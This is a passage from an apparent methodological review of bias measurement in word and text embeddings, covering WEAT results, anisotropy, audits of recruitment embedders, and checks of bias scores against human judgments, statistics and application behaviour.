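Dwyer and colleagues noticed that their result contradicts the original WEAT study, which found an effect of 1.89 in the same word2vec vectors. They suspect the results differ because they used words such as *he* and *she* instead of first names. The choice of words can't be the whole explanation, because Chaloner and Maldonado also used such words and found an effect of 1.37 in vectors trained on Google News.

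The choice of words could still explain why the effect size is only about 0.5. The lists have 42 words per gender, including *heiress*, *governess*, *sorority* and *fatherhood*, and *uncle* and *aunt* are each in the wrong list. Words this varied have a large spread within each list, which lowers the effect size. Because the lists are also long, an effect of 0.5 is far from what chance would produce.

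Some of the significant results are not very informative either. Every embedding except GPT-2 associated a privileged background with wealth, with effect sizes from 1.02 to 1.54. But the word lists for background and wealth both include *rich*, *wealthy*, *affluent* and *privileged*, so the test partly compares words with themselves.

On the analogy test, GPT-2 produced only 5 biased analogies, but this is weak evidence of low bias because 88 of its 95 answers made no sense. SBERT produced 4 biased analogies and 4 incorrect ones, which is much better evidence.

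The researchers also removed the gender direction and five others from every vector, a correction called hard debiasing. The work and family effect then fell to between −0.04 and 0.01 in all six embeddings. But a simple classifier could predict from a GloVe word's corrected vector, with 92% accuracy, which way the word had leaned before the correction. A published model may therefore have a WEAT score near zero because of a correction that leaves the association in its vectors.

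GPT-2 gave the strangest results when the researchers looked for its most biased words. The most female words included *excavator*, *excuses* and *excursion*, and the most male ones included *quartered* and *fortunately*. Almost the same words ranked highest for ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background. GPT-2 was also the only embedding in which a single direction explained more than 40% of the variation between the word pairs, which is normally a sign of a good direction.

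### Anisotropy

The geometry of GPT-2's vectors probably explains much of this. In many neural models, the vectors point in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. Cosine similarities are then high even between unrelated texts, and a few directions that have little to do with meaning account for most of the variation.

A simplified case shows the effect on cosines. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part of length m and an individual part of length 1, at right angles to each other. If the individual parts of two vectors have a cosine of c, the cosine of the whole vectors is

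(m² + c) / (m² + 1)

With no shared part, unrelated texts (c = 0) have a similarity of 0 and related texts (c = 0.5) have a similarity of 0.5. Adding a shared part three times as long as the individual part raises these similarities to 0.90 and 0.95. The average is much higher and the gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.05, although the texts and their relation are the same. GPT-2's average cosine of 0.997 would correspond to a shared part about 18 times as long as the individual part.

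Average similarities and differences between two similarities therefore cannot be compared directly across models. WEAT's effect size is safer to compare, because the shift and the shrinkage both cancel out in this simplified case. In real models they do not fully cancel out, which is why whitening the vectors changed so many of Ono and colleagues' results.

The simplest correction is centering, which subtracts the average vector from every vector and so removes the part they share. Researchers can also remove the top components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, but this may discard real information about gender or occupation.

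### Getting a single vector out of BERT

To get one vector per word from BERT, testers usually put the word into a short sentence with as little meaning as possible, such as "This is the …", and then choose which of the model's vectors to use. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, checked whether these choices matter. They drew 20 random groups of ten professions from a list of stereotypically female jobs and another 20 from a list of stereotypically male jobs, then scored the groups using different sentences. If the sentences were interchangeable, the groups would rank in the same order whichever sentence was used.

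One common method uses the vector of a marker that BERT adds at the start of every text. This vector is meant to represent the whole text. With it, scores from "This is the …" and "That is the …" correlated at only 0.55. "There is the …" and "The … is there" contain the same words, but their scores correlated at −0.07. Using the profession word's own vector instead raised these correlations to 0.97 and 0.47. With only 20 groups, a correlation below about 0.44 can't be distinguished from zero, so the exact values of the low ones mean little.

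The researchers also compared six ways of extracting a vector. The four that use the word's own vectors agreed fairly well with each other, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.92. Using the start marker in a template sentence gave results almost unrelated to those of the other five methods, with correlations from −0.19 to 0.06.

Delobelle and colleagues then compared whole bias measures on five models: two sizes of BERT, a multilingual BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. One measure, based on how much more probability the model assigns to *he* or *she* in a sentence, correlated with the other four at between −0.49 and 0.03. Those four correlated with each other at 0.50 to 0.94. With only five models, though, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant. They recommend testing the finished application instead of using measures based on embeddings.

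With current text embedding models, auditors don't have to choose a layer or a marker, because the developers specify how to get a single vector for a text. Auditors still have to choose the text, and some models also expect a prefix. The E5 models, for example, need "query:" or "passage:" in front of every input, depending on its role.

### Six text embedding models for recruitment

Recruitment software uses text embedders to turn résumés and job descriptions into vectors, then ranks matches between people and jobs by similarity. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, audited six multilingual models for this use. Yadav works at the recruitment company Randstad, but the audit used none of its data or production models.

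Two of the models, LaBSE and E5-Base, are general-purpose. The other four are E5 models fine-tuned (trained further) in one of two ways. In binary classification, the model learns to separate relevant pairs of documents from irrelevant ones. In knowledge distillation, it learns to reproduce the output of a teacher model, here the original E5 model of the same size.

Yadav used 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions and computed the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each profession. A high average counts as low bias because the model represents the two groups as similar. The audit also used StereoSet, where the score is a context sentence's average similarity to its stereotypical completions minus its average similarity to its anti-stereotypical ones. Asterisks in the table mark StereoSet scores that are not significant at the 5% level.

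| Model | Similarity of men's and women's biographies | StereoSet, profession | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.383 | 0.0037* | 0.0017* | 0.0060 |
| E5-Base | 0.776 | 0.0018* | −0.0017* | 0.0094 |
| E5-Base, binary | 0.764 | −0.0002* | 0.0142* | 0.0135* |
| E5-Base, distilled | 0.599 | 0.0129 | 0.0132 | −0.0004* |
| E5-Large, binary | 0.719 | −0.0015* | 0.0064* | 0.0127* |
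| E5-Large, distilled | 0.585 | 0.0066 | 0.0025* | 0.0073 |

LaBSE looks by far the most biased on the biographies, but Yadav warns against that reading because the two model families differ in anisotropy. All similarities are lower in LaBSE, including those unrelated to gender. The fair comparison is between a fine-tuned model and the model it started from. The audit did not include the original E5-Large, so the only baseline for the two large models is E5-Base, and their differences from it combine the effects of fine-tuning and model size.

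Fine-tuning E5-Base with binary training lowered the similarity by 0.012, which was not significant. Fine-tuning it with distillation lowered the similarity by 0.177, and the similarity fell in all 28 professions. Yadav concludes that distillation increases measured bias.

When Yadav centered the vectors or removed the top components, however, the difference between the distilled and original models was unstable and in some cases changed sign. The definition of the score suggests why. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs of a man and a woman equals the dot product of the two groups' average vectors:

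average of cos(m, f) = (average of m) · (average of f)

If men's and women's biographies had the same average vector, the model would show no average difference between them, and the score would be the squared length of that vector. That could be 0.78 in a model whose vectors are tightly packed and 0.60 in one whose vectors are more spread out. So the score can drop from 0.78 to 0.60 without any change in how the model treats gender. Comparing the score with the average similarity among men and among women would show whether the two groups had moved apart.

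Distillation could well have spread the vectors out. Yadav names MarginMSE as an example of the training objective. MarginMSE trains the model to match the teacher's difference in score between a relevant and an irrelevant document. Adding the same amount to all similarities doesn't change that difference, so if Yadav used this objective, it did nothing to keep the overall level of similarity near the original.

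Yadav therefore relies on StereoSet, which compares two similarities within the same model. The strongest evidence there is the profession score of the distilled E5-Base, whose p-value of 0.0004 remains significant after correction for all 24 tests in the audit. Distillation also raised the gender score but removed the preference for racial stereotypes. The binary model's gender score was slightly higher than the distilled model's, though only the distilled model's was significant, so the audit gives little reason to call binary training safer on gender. No test compares the StereoSet scores of two models directly. StereoSet also isn't fully protected from the geometric problem, because a difference between two cosines grows when the vectors spread out.

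### Millions of pairs from a few thousand people

An early version of Yadav's analysis made a statistical error that other audits could easily repeat. When comparing two models, it treated every pairing of a man's biography with a woman's as a separate observation. The largest profession has up to 290 million such pairs. The test gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference in average similarity of only 0.0046.

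The pairs aren't independent, because each biography appears in thousands of them, and one unusual biography shifts all of those similarities at once. If the similarities had a standard deviation of 0.1, a test that treated 290 million pairs as independent would put the standard error of their average at about 0.000006, and almost any difference between two models would be statistically significant.

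The corrected analysis compares the models profession by profession, which gives 28 paired differences. To estimate the uncertainty of a single profession's score, it repeatedly draws new samples of people, recomputes the two average vectors and takes their dot product. This method uses the real sample size and is much faster than rebuilding the full table of pairs.

The correction doesn't solve anisotropy. The distilled E5-Base still differs from the original with a p-value of 0.0000000075, the lowest possible for 28 professions, which occurs when they all move in the same direction. If distillation spreads out all the vectors, the professions will move together whether or not gender is involved. The test shows that the similarity fell, but the cause could still be geometric.

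### Job advertisements in two current embedders

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) ran WEAT on two current text embedding models, one from the Gemma family and one from Qwen3. The targets were 40 invented job advertisements, half with "agentic" words such as *competitive* and *decisive* and half with "communal" words such as *supportive* and *cooperative*. The attributes were the eight male and eight female terms from the original tests, including *he*, *she*, *son* and *daughter*.

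The agentic advertisements lay closer to the male terms in both models. The effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45, well above the roughly 0.62 required for significance in a two-sided test with 20 texts per set. Job titles alone gave effect sizes of 1.42 for Gemma and 1.45 for Qwen3. The lowest effect size came from Gemma with the full descriptions.

The high scores for titles suggest the test measures something other than style. The agentic titles include Construction Project Manager and Software Architect, and the communal ones include Receptionist and Early Childhood Assistant. Few of these titles contain agentic or communal words, but the jobs they name have very different shares of men and women. Using both styles of description under the same job title would separate wording from occupation, as the researchers did in their experiments on race.

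The study used lists of eight terms per gender rather than a single word for each. It gives no scores for single words, so the effect of that choice on these two models is unknown.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi also asked six chat models to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. Female candidates averaged 6.72 for the agentic advertisements and 7.53 for the communal ones, while male candidates' ratings hardly differed. The gap for women remained when the models were given only the job description, but was not significant when they were given only the title. In the Gemma embedder, however, titles had a larger effect than descriptions. Because the chat models and the embedders are different models, these results don't directly contradict each other, but the WEAT scores only weakly support the claim that wording drives the ratings.

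### Skin tones in emojis

*Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026), a study of emojis, found that the sign of a WEAT score can depend on the model even when the test items are identical. The researchers took vectors from four language models: Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. These models were built to generate text rather than embed it, so the researchers used the internal vector at an emoji's last token. They compared skin-tone versions of 82 emojis that show people in roles such as professions. The two attribute sets were "good" emojis and "bad" emojis.

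Skin-tone bias could hardly be measured in the older word vectors because they include few or no emojis with skin tones. GloVe's Twitter vectors cover 139 emojis, none with a skin tone, and fastText's Common Crawl vectors cover 642, 5 of them with a skin tone. A lack of measurable bias in these sets therefore doesn't show that they are unbiased.

For the lightest against the darkest skin tone, the average effect size over 82 roles was 1.61 in Gemma, 1.22 in Llama, 1.66 in Qwen and −1.46 in Mistral. A positive value means that the light version is closer to the good emojis. Each test has just one emoji per target set, so its effect size can only be 2 or −2. The averages therefore reflect how many roles have a positive value, not how strong the associations are. All the published averages for these four models correspond to whole numbers of roles, which the table lists. The table's last column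 comes from a different test, which compares all light emojis with all dark ones on the word lists of the original WEAT study.

| Model | Roles in which the light version is closer to the good emojis | Average effect size, roles | Average effect size, original word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 74 of 82 | 1.61 | −0.30 |
| Llama | 66 of 82 | 1.22 | −0.47 |
| Mistral | 11 of 82 | −1.46 | 0.20 |
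| Qwen | 75 of 82 | 1.66 | 0.24 |

The counts show that the difference has a consistent direction within each model, but they don't measure its size, which could be tiny in every role. The 82 roles also aren't independent. Each dark-skinned emoji contains the same skin-tone modifier, so a single quirk in how a model represents that modifier could shift most of the roles in the same direction. Mistral, for instance, splits the darkest modifier into five tokens and each of the others into two.

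Only Qwen's score has the same sign in both tests. Li and colleagues interpret a positive score on the original word lists as an association with culturally positive concepts. This interpretation makes sense for pleasant and unpleasant words, but the average also includes contrasts such as career and family, where neither side is obviously positive. The disagreement between the two tests may therefore come from the word lists as much as from the models.

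## Checks of bias scores against human judgments, statistics and application behaviour

When two embeddings get different scores on the same bias test, finding out which score is closer to the truth requires evidence from outside the vectors rather than another bias score. Researchers have used human judgments, social statistics and the behaviour of software built on the embeddings.

Comparing bias scores with human judgments assumes that the people who answered the questions think much like the people who wrote the text. Comparing them with statistics assumes that text should match facts such as the share of nurses who are women, although many people would call an association a bias only if it goes beyond the facts. Testing an application assumes that it depends on the same association that the bias score measures.

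Most of these checks use correlations, which ignore the scale of the scores. If one embedding gives every occupation exactly twice the score that another does, both correlate equally well with the outside measure. A high correlation across occupations therefore shows that an embedding puts *nurse* and *engineer* in the right order, but not how much bias it contains. When two WEAT scores differ, the difference is usually in the amount of bias.

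### Women's share of each occupation

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared the gender scores of 66 occupations with the percentage of women who worked in them in the US in 2015. Their score for a word w is

‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖

Here m and f are the average vectors of 20 male and 20 female words, so the score is positive when w lies closer to the female words. The score accounted for 46% of the variation between occupations in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, 13% in GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl and 9% in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia.

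All three links were statistically significant, and Garg and colleagues present the GloVe results as further support for the method. Word2vec's much closer fit may not be due to its algorithm, because the training text also differed, and skip-gram and GloVe did equally well in Valentini and colleagues' comparison with occupational statistics. The correlation of 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues found for GloVe's Common Crawl vectors corresponds to 81% of the variation. If Garg and colleagues used the same file, the drop from 81% to 13% comes from the choice of occupations, the gender words and the formula. In that case, agreement with statistics depends on the whole procedure and is weak evidence about the embedding itself.

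Besides measuring correlation, Garg and colleagues checked whether occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero, as they should if the score itself doesn't favour either gender. These occupations did score close to zero in the Google News vectors, but in the two GloVe sets the fitted line was slightly off zero for them.

The Google News scores matched stereotypes better than they matched employment. For a smaller set of occupations, US crowdworkers rated how stereotypically male or female each job was. These ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding scores, while women's actual share of the jobs accounted for 41%. With both in one regression, only the ratings remained significant. The score for *nurse* was more female than employment figures would predict, and the score for *secretary* was more male, perhaps because news stories often mention secretaries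 of state.

The two standards can therefore rank embeddings differently. An embedding that perfectly reproduces popular stereotypes is excellent for studying the history of attitudes but, for the same reason, a poor choice for sorting job applications.

The same study makes a less convincing claim about the size of the scores, which it computed from vectors for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Garg and colleagues write that a score of −0.05 corresponds to a workforce that is about 12% women, whatever the decade. But the slope of their regression falls from 47 for 1910 to 22 for 1990. If each line passes through the origin, as they report is roughly true, the same score corresponds to about 9% women in 1910 and 25% in 1990, even though the vectors were trained with one algorithm on similar sources.

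### Gender gaps in US states

Friedman and colleagues compared four algorithms on tweets from US states. Gender associations were related to social statistics with all four, most strongly with skip-gram. They posted the study in January 2026, but the tweets and the newest works it cites date from 2018, so it belongs with the older evidence on word vectors.

Friedman and colleagues also compared three scoring rules on the skip-gram vectors. Their usual score explained 61% of the variation for threat words and the pay gap, and 49% for crime words and women's share of state legislators. The difference of distances that Garg and colleagues used explained 52% and 39%, and the ratio of the two distances explained 49% and 38%. The choice of rule made almost no difference for science and alumni words.

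These vectors probably contain real information about gender. The main analysis of the states compares nine word lists with five statistics, giving 45 combinations. If all 45 were noise, the best would typically account for about 10% of the variation between the 51 regions. The best combination, threat words and the pay gap, accounted for 51%. In a parallel analysis of 99 countries, the gender lean of words about government accounted for 28% of the variation in women's political empowerment, while none of four random word lists exceeded 9% on any statistic.

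The ranking of the algorithms is much weaker evidence. The three combinations compared were among the strongest in the main analysis, which used skip-gram, so the comparison favoured skip-gram. Selecting the words within each list using all the states also inflated the percentages. When Friedman and colleagues selected them using only a fifth of the states, the figure for threat words was 51% instead of 61%.

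The percentages are also imprecise because there are so few regions. For threat words, the 95% interval runs from roughly 41% to 76% for skip-gram and from 10% to 51% for GloVe, without accounting for the selection of words. That every algorithm recovered the pattern is therefore more informative than which one ranked first. Showing that one algorithm is best would require choosing it on some states or statistics and then testing it on others.

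### Implicit associations in 25 languages

Comparing languages comes closer to testing the amount of bias, because each language has its own embedding and effect size. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) computed WEAT effect sizes for the association between men and careers in fastText vectors for 25 languages, and compared them with Implicit Association Test results on the same subject from about 657,000 people in 39 countries. The vectors came from Wikipedia and, for 20 of the languages, also from film and television subtitles.

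Languages with a stronger association of men with careers and women with family in text tended to have speakers with a stronger implicit association of the same kind. The correlation was 0.50 for subtitles (95% interval 0.08 to 0.77) and 0.48 for Wikipedia (95% interval 0.11 to 0.74). Neither corpus had a reliable correlation with the strength of association that people reported when asked directly.

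Languages' scores from the two corpora, subtitles and Wikipedia, correlated at only 0.51, so a language's place in the ranking depends a good deal on the text. If both sets of scores were equally noisy measurements of one underlying association, either would be expected to correlate at most √0.51, or 0.71, with even a perfect outside measure. Results for single words were steadier. For 4,671 English words, the embedding's gender scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63 for subtitles and 0.59 for Wikipedia.

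The comparison with statistics gave less consistent results. Countries whose languages had a stronger career association in subtitles had a smaller share of women among graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (correlation −0.55). With Wikipedia, the correlation was −0.19 and not significant. With about 20 languages in each comparison, the difference between the two correlations is within the range of chance, so it does not show that subtitles are the better text for measuring stereotypes.

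Lewis and Lupyan don't claim that language causes the stereotypes. Other differences between countries could also explain part of the link between bias in text and people's implicit associations. The median age of a country's population correlated with implicit associations at 0.61, more strongly than either text measure did. The participants took the test in English, and Lewis and Lupyan had to assume that most spoke their country's main language natively.

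Their strongest protection against picking results afterwards is a separate preregistered analysis, which used 31 versions of the Implicit Association Test on contrasts such as money and love or team and individual. They predicted that where American text had a stronger association than British text, American participants would too, and vice versa. The differences in text and in participants had a modest correlation of 0.30, which was significant and in the predicted direction. This supports the general method but doesn't help to choose between algorithms, because all the main results use fastText.

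The choice of statistic can reverse the conclusion about whether bias scores are valid. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) found the pattern in its title by applying WEAT to fastText vectors for 82 Wikipedias and 75 Common Crawl collections. Lewis and Lupyan also found a stronger career association in the languages of richer countries (0.58). An auditor who expected less stereotyped text from richer countries would reject these scores, although the share of women among science graduates appears to confirm them.

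Human judgments are less helpful for checking bias scores on race. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared released word vectors with surveys on 17 dimensions of social meaning. The match was close on average but much better for gender than for race, and they had high confidence only in the most salient biases. Unfortunately, algorithms disagree most on the tests with African American names.

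### Articles from liberal and conservative outlets

Researchers can also test bias scores on texts whose relative bias they think they know. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, collected 520,798 articles that 47 US news outlets published from 2010 to 2021. They sorted the articles into liberal, neutral and conservative groups using an aggregator's ratings of the outlets. Psychological research has found that conservatives report more prejudice toward groups that challenge traditional values, while liberals put more weight on social equality. Conservative articles should therefore score higher on bias against women, African Americans and Muslims.

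The team then computed vectors for each group of articles in four ways:

- word2vec, the standard method.
- A "frequency-agnostic" network, which learns word vectors while a second network tries to tell common words from rare ones. Training makes the second network's task as hard as possible.
- BERT, trained further on the articles and then given each test word alone.
- "Decontextualized" BERT, which reads a word in all its sentences in the articles and averages the resulting vectors.

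The table shows how well vector similarities correlate with human ratings of word similarity, as a range across the three groups. The other columns give the WEAT score for conservative articles minus the score for liberal ones, a difference that should be positive.

| Method | Word similarity | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | −0.02 to 0.07 | 0.381 | 0.038 | −0.600 |
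| Frequency-agnostic | 0.55 to 0.57 | 0.131 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| BERT, trained further | 0.25 to 0.48 | 0.396 | −0.182 | −0.431 |
| BERT, decontextualized | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

BERT with further training did best on gender, the frequency-agnostic network was best on ethnicity, and decontextualized BERT was best on religion. Only the frequency-agnostic network and decontextualized BERT produced differences with the expected sign on all three, and most of those differences were tiny. The largest difference in the wrong direction was for word2vec on religion.

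It is hard to judge the standard method by the word2vec result, because the vectors' word-similarity scores are practically zero and they seem to contain hardly any meaning. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that the corpus was too small, but a problem in training or testing these vectors seems at least as likely. Even the smallest group here has almost 90,000 articles, and in the Arabic news experiments, CBOW vectors trained on just 300,000 sentences matched human similarity ratings much better.

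These nearly meaningless vectors still ranked second on gender and ethnicity, which reveals a weakness in how the study judges accuracy. It treats a larger gap between conservative and liberal articles as more accurate, up to the maximum of 4, although nobody knows how large the real gap is. Noise can produce a gap of 0.38 as easily as real differences can. The expectation may also be wrong for WEAT, because a newspaper that often reports on racism could print African American names near unpleasant words even if its journalists are egalitarian. Spliethöver and colleagues themselves mention that bias may be too implicit for word lists to capture and that outlets use different words for the same group.

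The choice of method changed the bias score about four times as much as the outlet's politics did, a result that doesn't depend on the psychology. For the same group of articles and the same kind of bias, the highest and lowest scores from the four methods were 0.84 apart on average. Within a single method, scores for liberal and conservative articles differed by an average of 0.20.

### Bias in software built on the vectors

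Auditors usually care more about how software that uses word vectors affects people than about the vectors themselves. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) tested whether WEAT predicts those effects. They made many versions of skip-gram and fastText vectors with more or less bias, either by removing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences before training or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart afterwards. They then trained software on each version and correlated the software's bias with the vectors' WEAT effect size.

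One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The doctor called the nurse because she needed help with a patient", the software should be able to link *she* to the doctor as well as it would link *he*. The other task was to detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers measured bias as a gap between groups in precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) or recall (the share of correct items the software finds).

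No relationship between bias scores and application behaviour held across tasks, languages and algorithms. On the pronoun task, skip-gram had a moderate positive correlation and fastText had none. English hate speech detection had no overall correlation. In recall, changing the vectors after training produced a moderate positive correlation and changing the text produced a negative one, so the two canceled out. Spanish had no reliable positive correlation for bias against women or migrants.

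Before any of these changes, the two algorithms had produced opposite biases in precision from the same kind of tweets. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With skip-gram, it was 4 points lower. Recall was 6 points lower for hate speech aimed at men with both algorithms. The choice of algorithm can therefore change the direction of bias in working software too, depending on whether bias is judged by false alarms or by missed hate speech.

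Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two tests being compared measured different things, since WEAT's T7 is about math and the arts and the pronoun test is about jobs. They built new WEAT word lists from each task's data and repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and the gender gap in each task.

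| Word lists for WEAT | Pronouns, skip-gram | Pronouns, fastText | Hate speech, both algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the task's own data | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Original lists (T6 to T8) | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

Matching the words raised the correlation for pronouns from almost zero to very high, but had little effect on the one for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so the software depends on more than the vectors of the listed words. Their tests of racial bias in hate speech detection also gave only weak correlations, from −0.23 to 0.24.

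The high correlations show that WEAT can track a deliberate change within one algorithm. An auditor would also want to know whether WEAT correctly ranks two unaltered embeddings from different algorithms, which the experiment doesn't show. When Katô and Miyao switched to the matched lists, they also used expanded versions of those lists to alter the embeddings. This moved the same job words and pronouns on which the software was then tested, so it is unsurprising that both measures changed. At a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun software still performed better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

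Tests of neural language models also suggest that the correlation between internal bias and bias in a task depends on the dataset used. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure of internal bias that had correlated strongly with task bias when both used the same dataset. When the internal measure used a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in task bias.

More recent work has been somewhat more favorable to internal measures. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metrics for a pretrained language model and for the tasks it performs, and found that biases can carry over from the model to the tasks. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the wider evidence as mixed. Some studies that trained models further for a task found weak links between internal bias and bias in tasks, while studies that used prompts or had models write summaries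 found stronger ones. These results concern language models, so they don't establish that a WEAT score for a current text embedding model predicts unfair search or matching.

Testing the software directly does not always give a single answer either. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) compared a baseline ranking with nine bias variants. All nine passed the 0.80 threshold on how many of the original top ten stayed there and on how many relevant results appeared in the top 15. On a measure that also considers the order of the top 15, two variants and the baseline needed investigation. The system ranked results imperfectly even before any demographic change, so a low score on that measure is not by itself evidence of bias.

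## How to run and report a bias audit when scores depend on the model

An auditor may want to know whether one deployed model is biased, whether a corpus or the society behind it is biased, or whether one model is less biased than another. These questions need different designs because variation that matters for one can be noise for another. If a random seed happens to leave a company's model with a strong stereotype, the company's users still get it, so an audit of the model should count it. A historian who uses the same vectors to study a decade of newspapers should try to average out the seed's effect.

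### Auditing a deployed model

Auditors of a deployed model should test the exact version in use, in its users' language and on the kind of text it will process. They have no reason to retrain it with other seeds, but they need to choose the test texts carefully. Yadav considered seven tests for the recruitment models and kept two, the biographies and StereoSet. Yadav rejected the other five, including WEAT, because they suit other kinds of model or use text unlike a résumé.

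In an early analysis without significance tests, a model fine-tuned on job categories ranked best on StereoSet and worst on the biographies. Yadav doesn't present this as a finding, but an auditor who ran only one of the two tests could easily have picked or rejected that model because of which test they chose.

Dwyer and colleagues also recommend using several measures and judging bias separately for each use. In one of their examples, a customer service program finds information by comparing embeddings, so two customers with the same problem could get different answers because they word it differently. An auditor can test for this by writing each question in several dialects or styles and comparing the documents the program retrieves. This test is more useful than another WEAT score, because WEAT scores are only weakly linked to how applications behave. Yadav's audit did not test actual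 rankings and lists this as a limitation.

A test that finds no significant bias may be too weak to detect it. Yadav had only 79 candidate sentences from StereoSet's religion category, and no model had a significant score on it. Yadav describes the category as underpowered rather than concluding that the models are unbiased. An audit can show how sensitive its test is by reporting the smallest effect that would have been significant, which is about 0.85 for WEAT with eight words per set.

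### Auditing a corpus or a society

A claim about a corpus should not depend on one embedding of it. The direct approach is to train several algorithms on the same text, each with several seeds. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) did this with three sets of vectors per algorithm and ran WEAT on every set. Three runs can reveal a very unstable score but give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. With five runs, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 2.9 times.

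For a claim about society, researchers can also compare many released models. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, reported that English terms with more masculine associations tend to be more abstract. They used about 103,000 words and phrases. People had rated most of these from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). In each of 12 models, they averaged five gender base pairs into a direction and measured every term's cosine with it. The table shows the correlation between masculine association and concreteness. A negative value means more masculine terms are more abstract.

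| Model | Words and phrases | Words only | Phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | −0.200 | −0.070 | −0.317 |
| word2vec | −0.208 | −0.115 | −0.322 |
| GloVe | −0.200 | −0.076 | −0.324 |
| ConceptNet | −0.093 | 0.037 | −0.189 |
| BERT | −0.165 | −0.113 | −0.267 |
| DistilBERT | −0.187 | −0.042 | −0.278 |
| RoBERTa | −0.066 | −0.026 | −0.108 |
| GPT-2 | −0.186 | −0.017 | −0.307 |
| MPNet | −0.158 | −0.057 | −0.235 |
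| Qwen3 | −0.223 | −0.209 | −0.232 |
| Nomic | −0.233 | −0.182 | −0.267 |
| OpenAI | −0.165 | −0.150 | −0.180 |
| Average | −0.174 | −0.085 | −0.252 |

For words and phrases together, the correlation is negative in all 12 models, ranging from −0.233 to −0.066. For single words, it is negative in every model except ConceptNet. Controlling for word frequency, which can distort gender scores, hardly changed the average correlation for single words.

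This is a good way to report a result, because readers can see the average, the spread and the exception. They can also see that the link is weak, since a correlation of −0.174 accounts for about 3% of the variation between terms. Average concreteness is 3.42 in the most feminine tenth of the terms and 2.83 in the most masculine tenth.

The table also shows that they would have learned little from testing a single model, because the correlation varies between models. On single words, it is −0.209 in Qwen3 and −0.017 in GPT-2. The average correlation on single words is stronger in the four text embedding models (the last four in the table) than in the four sets of word vectors (−0.15 against −0.06), but on phrases it is weaker (−0.23 against −0.29).

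### Twelve models are fewer than twelve independent samples

Guilbeault and Desikan give a 95% interval of −0.205 to −0.142 for the overall average. They calculate it as if the models were independent, but many of the models share training text or are derived from one another. DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT, ConceptNet's vectors are partly built from word2vec and GloVe vectors, and at least five of the 12 models were trained on Wikipedia. Yadav made a similar mistake with pairs of biographies in an early analysis.

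If the results of any two models have a correlation of ρ, an interval based on 12 models should be wider by a factor of

√((1 + 11ρ) / (1 − ρ))

Nobody has measured ρ for these models. If it were 0.5, the factor would be 3.6, and the interval for words and phrases together would run from −0.29 to −0.06, which still excludes zero. The interval for single words would run from −0.25 to 0.08, so the evidence for single words would no longer be conclusive.

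A simple precaution is to group models that share training text or derive from the same earlier model, and check whether the result holds in each group. Even then, agreement between models trained on English web text mainly shows that the pattern is in that text. Linking the pattern to what people think requires other evidence. Guilbeault and Desikan used word associations from human participants and found the same tendency in them.

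### Replications in four languages

Guilbeault and Desikan repeated the single-word analysis in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian, using separate native-speaker ratings and word vectors for each language. The last column gives the range of results when a single pair of kinship or role words, such as *father* and *mother*, defines the gender direction.

| Language | Words | Five base pairs | Ten base pairs | Single base pairs |
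|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 23,758 | −0.268 | −0.292 | −0.375 to 0.239 |
| Estonian | 33,031 | −0.124 | −0.141 | −0.295 to 0.054 |
| Mandarin | 23,961 | −0.111 | −0.193 | −0.332 to 0.139 |
| Persian | 2,924 | −0.194 | −0.208 | −0.299 to 0.131 |

The averages over several pairs all have the expected sign, but in every language at least one pair gives the opposite sign. An audit that used only *man* and *woman* would have found a reversed association in Dutch and Estonian.

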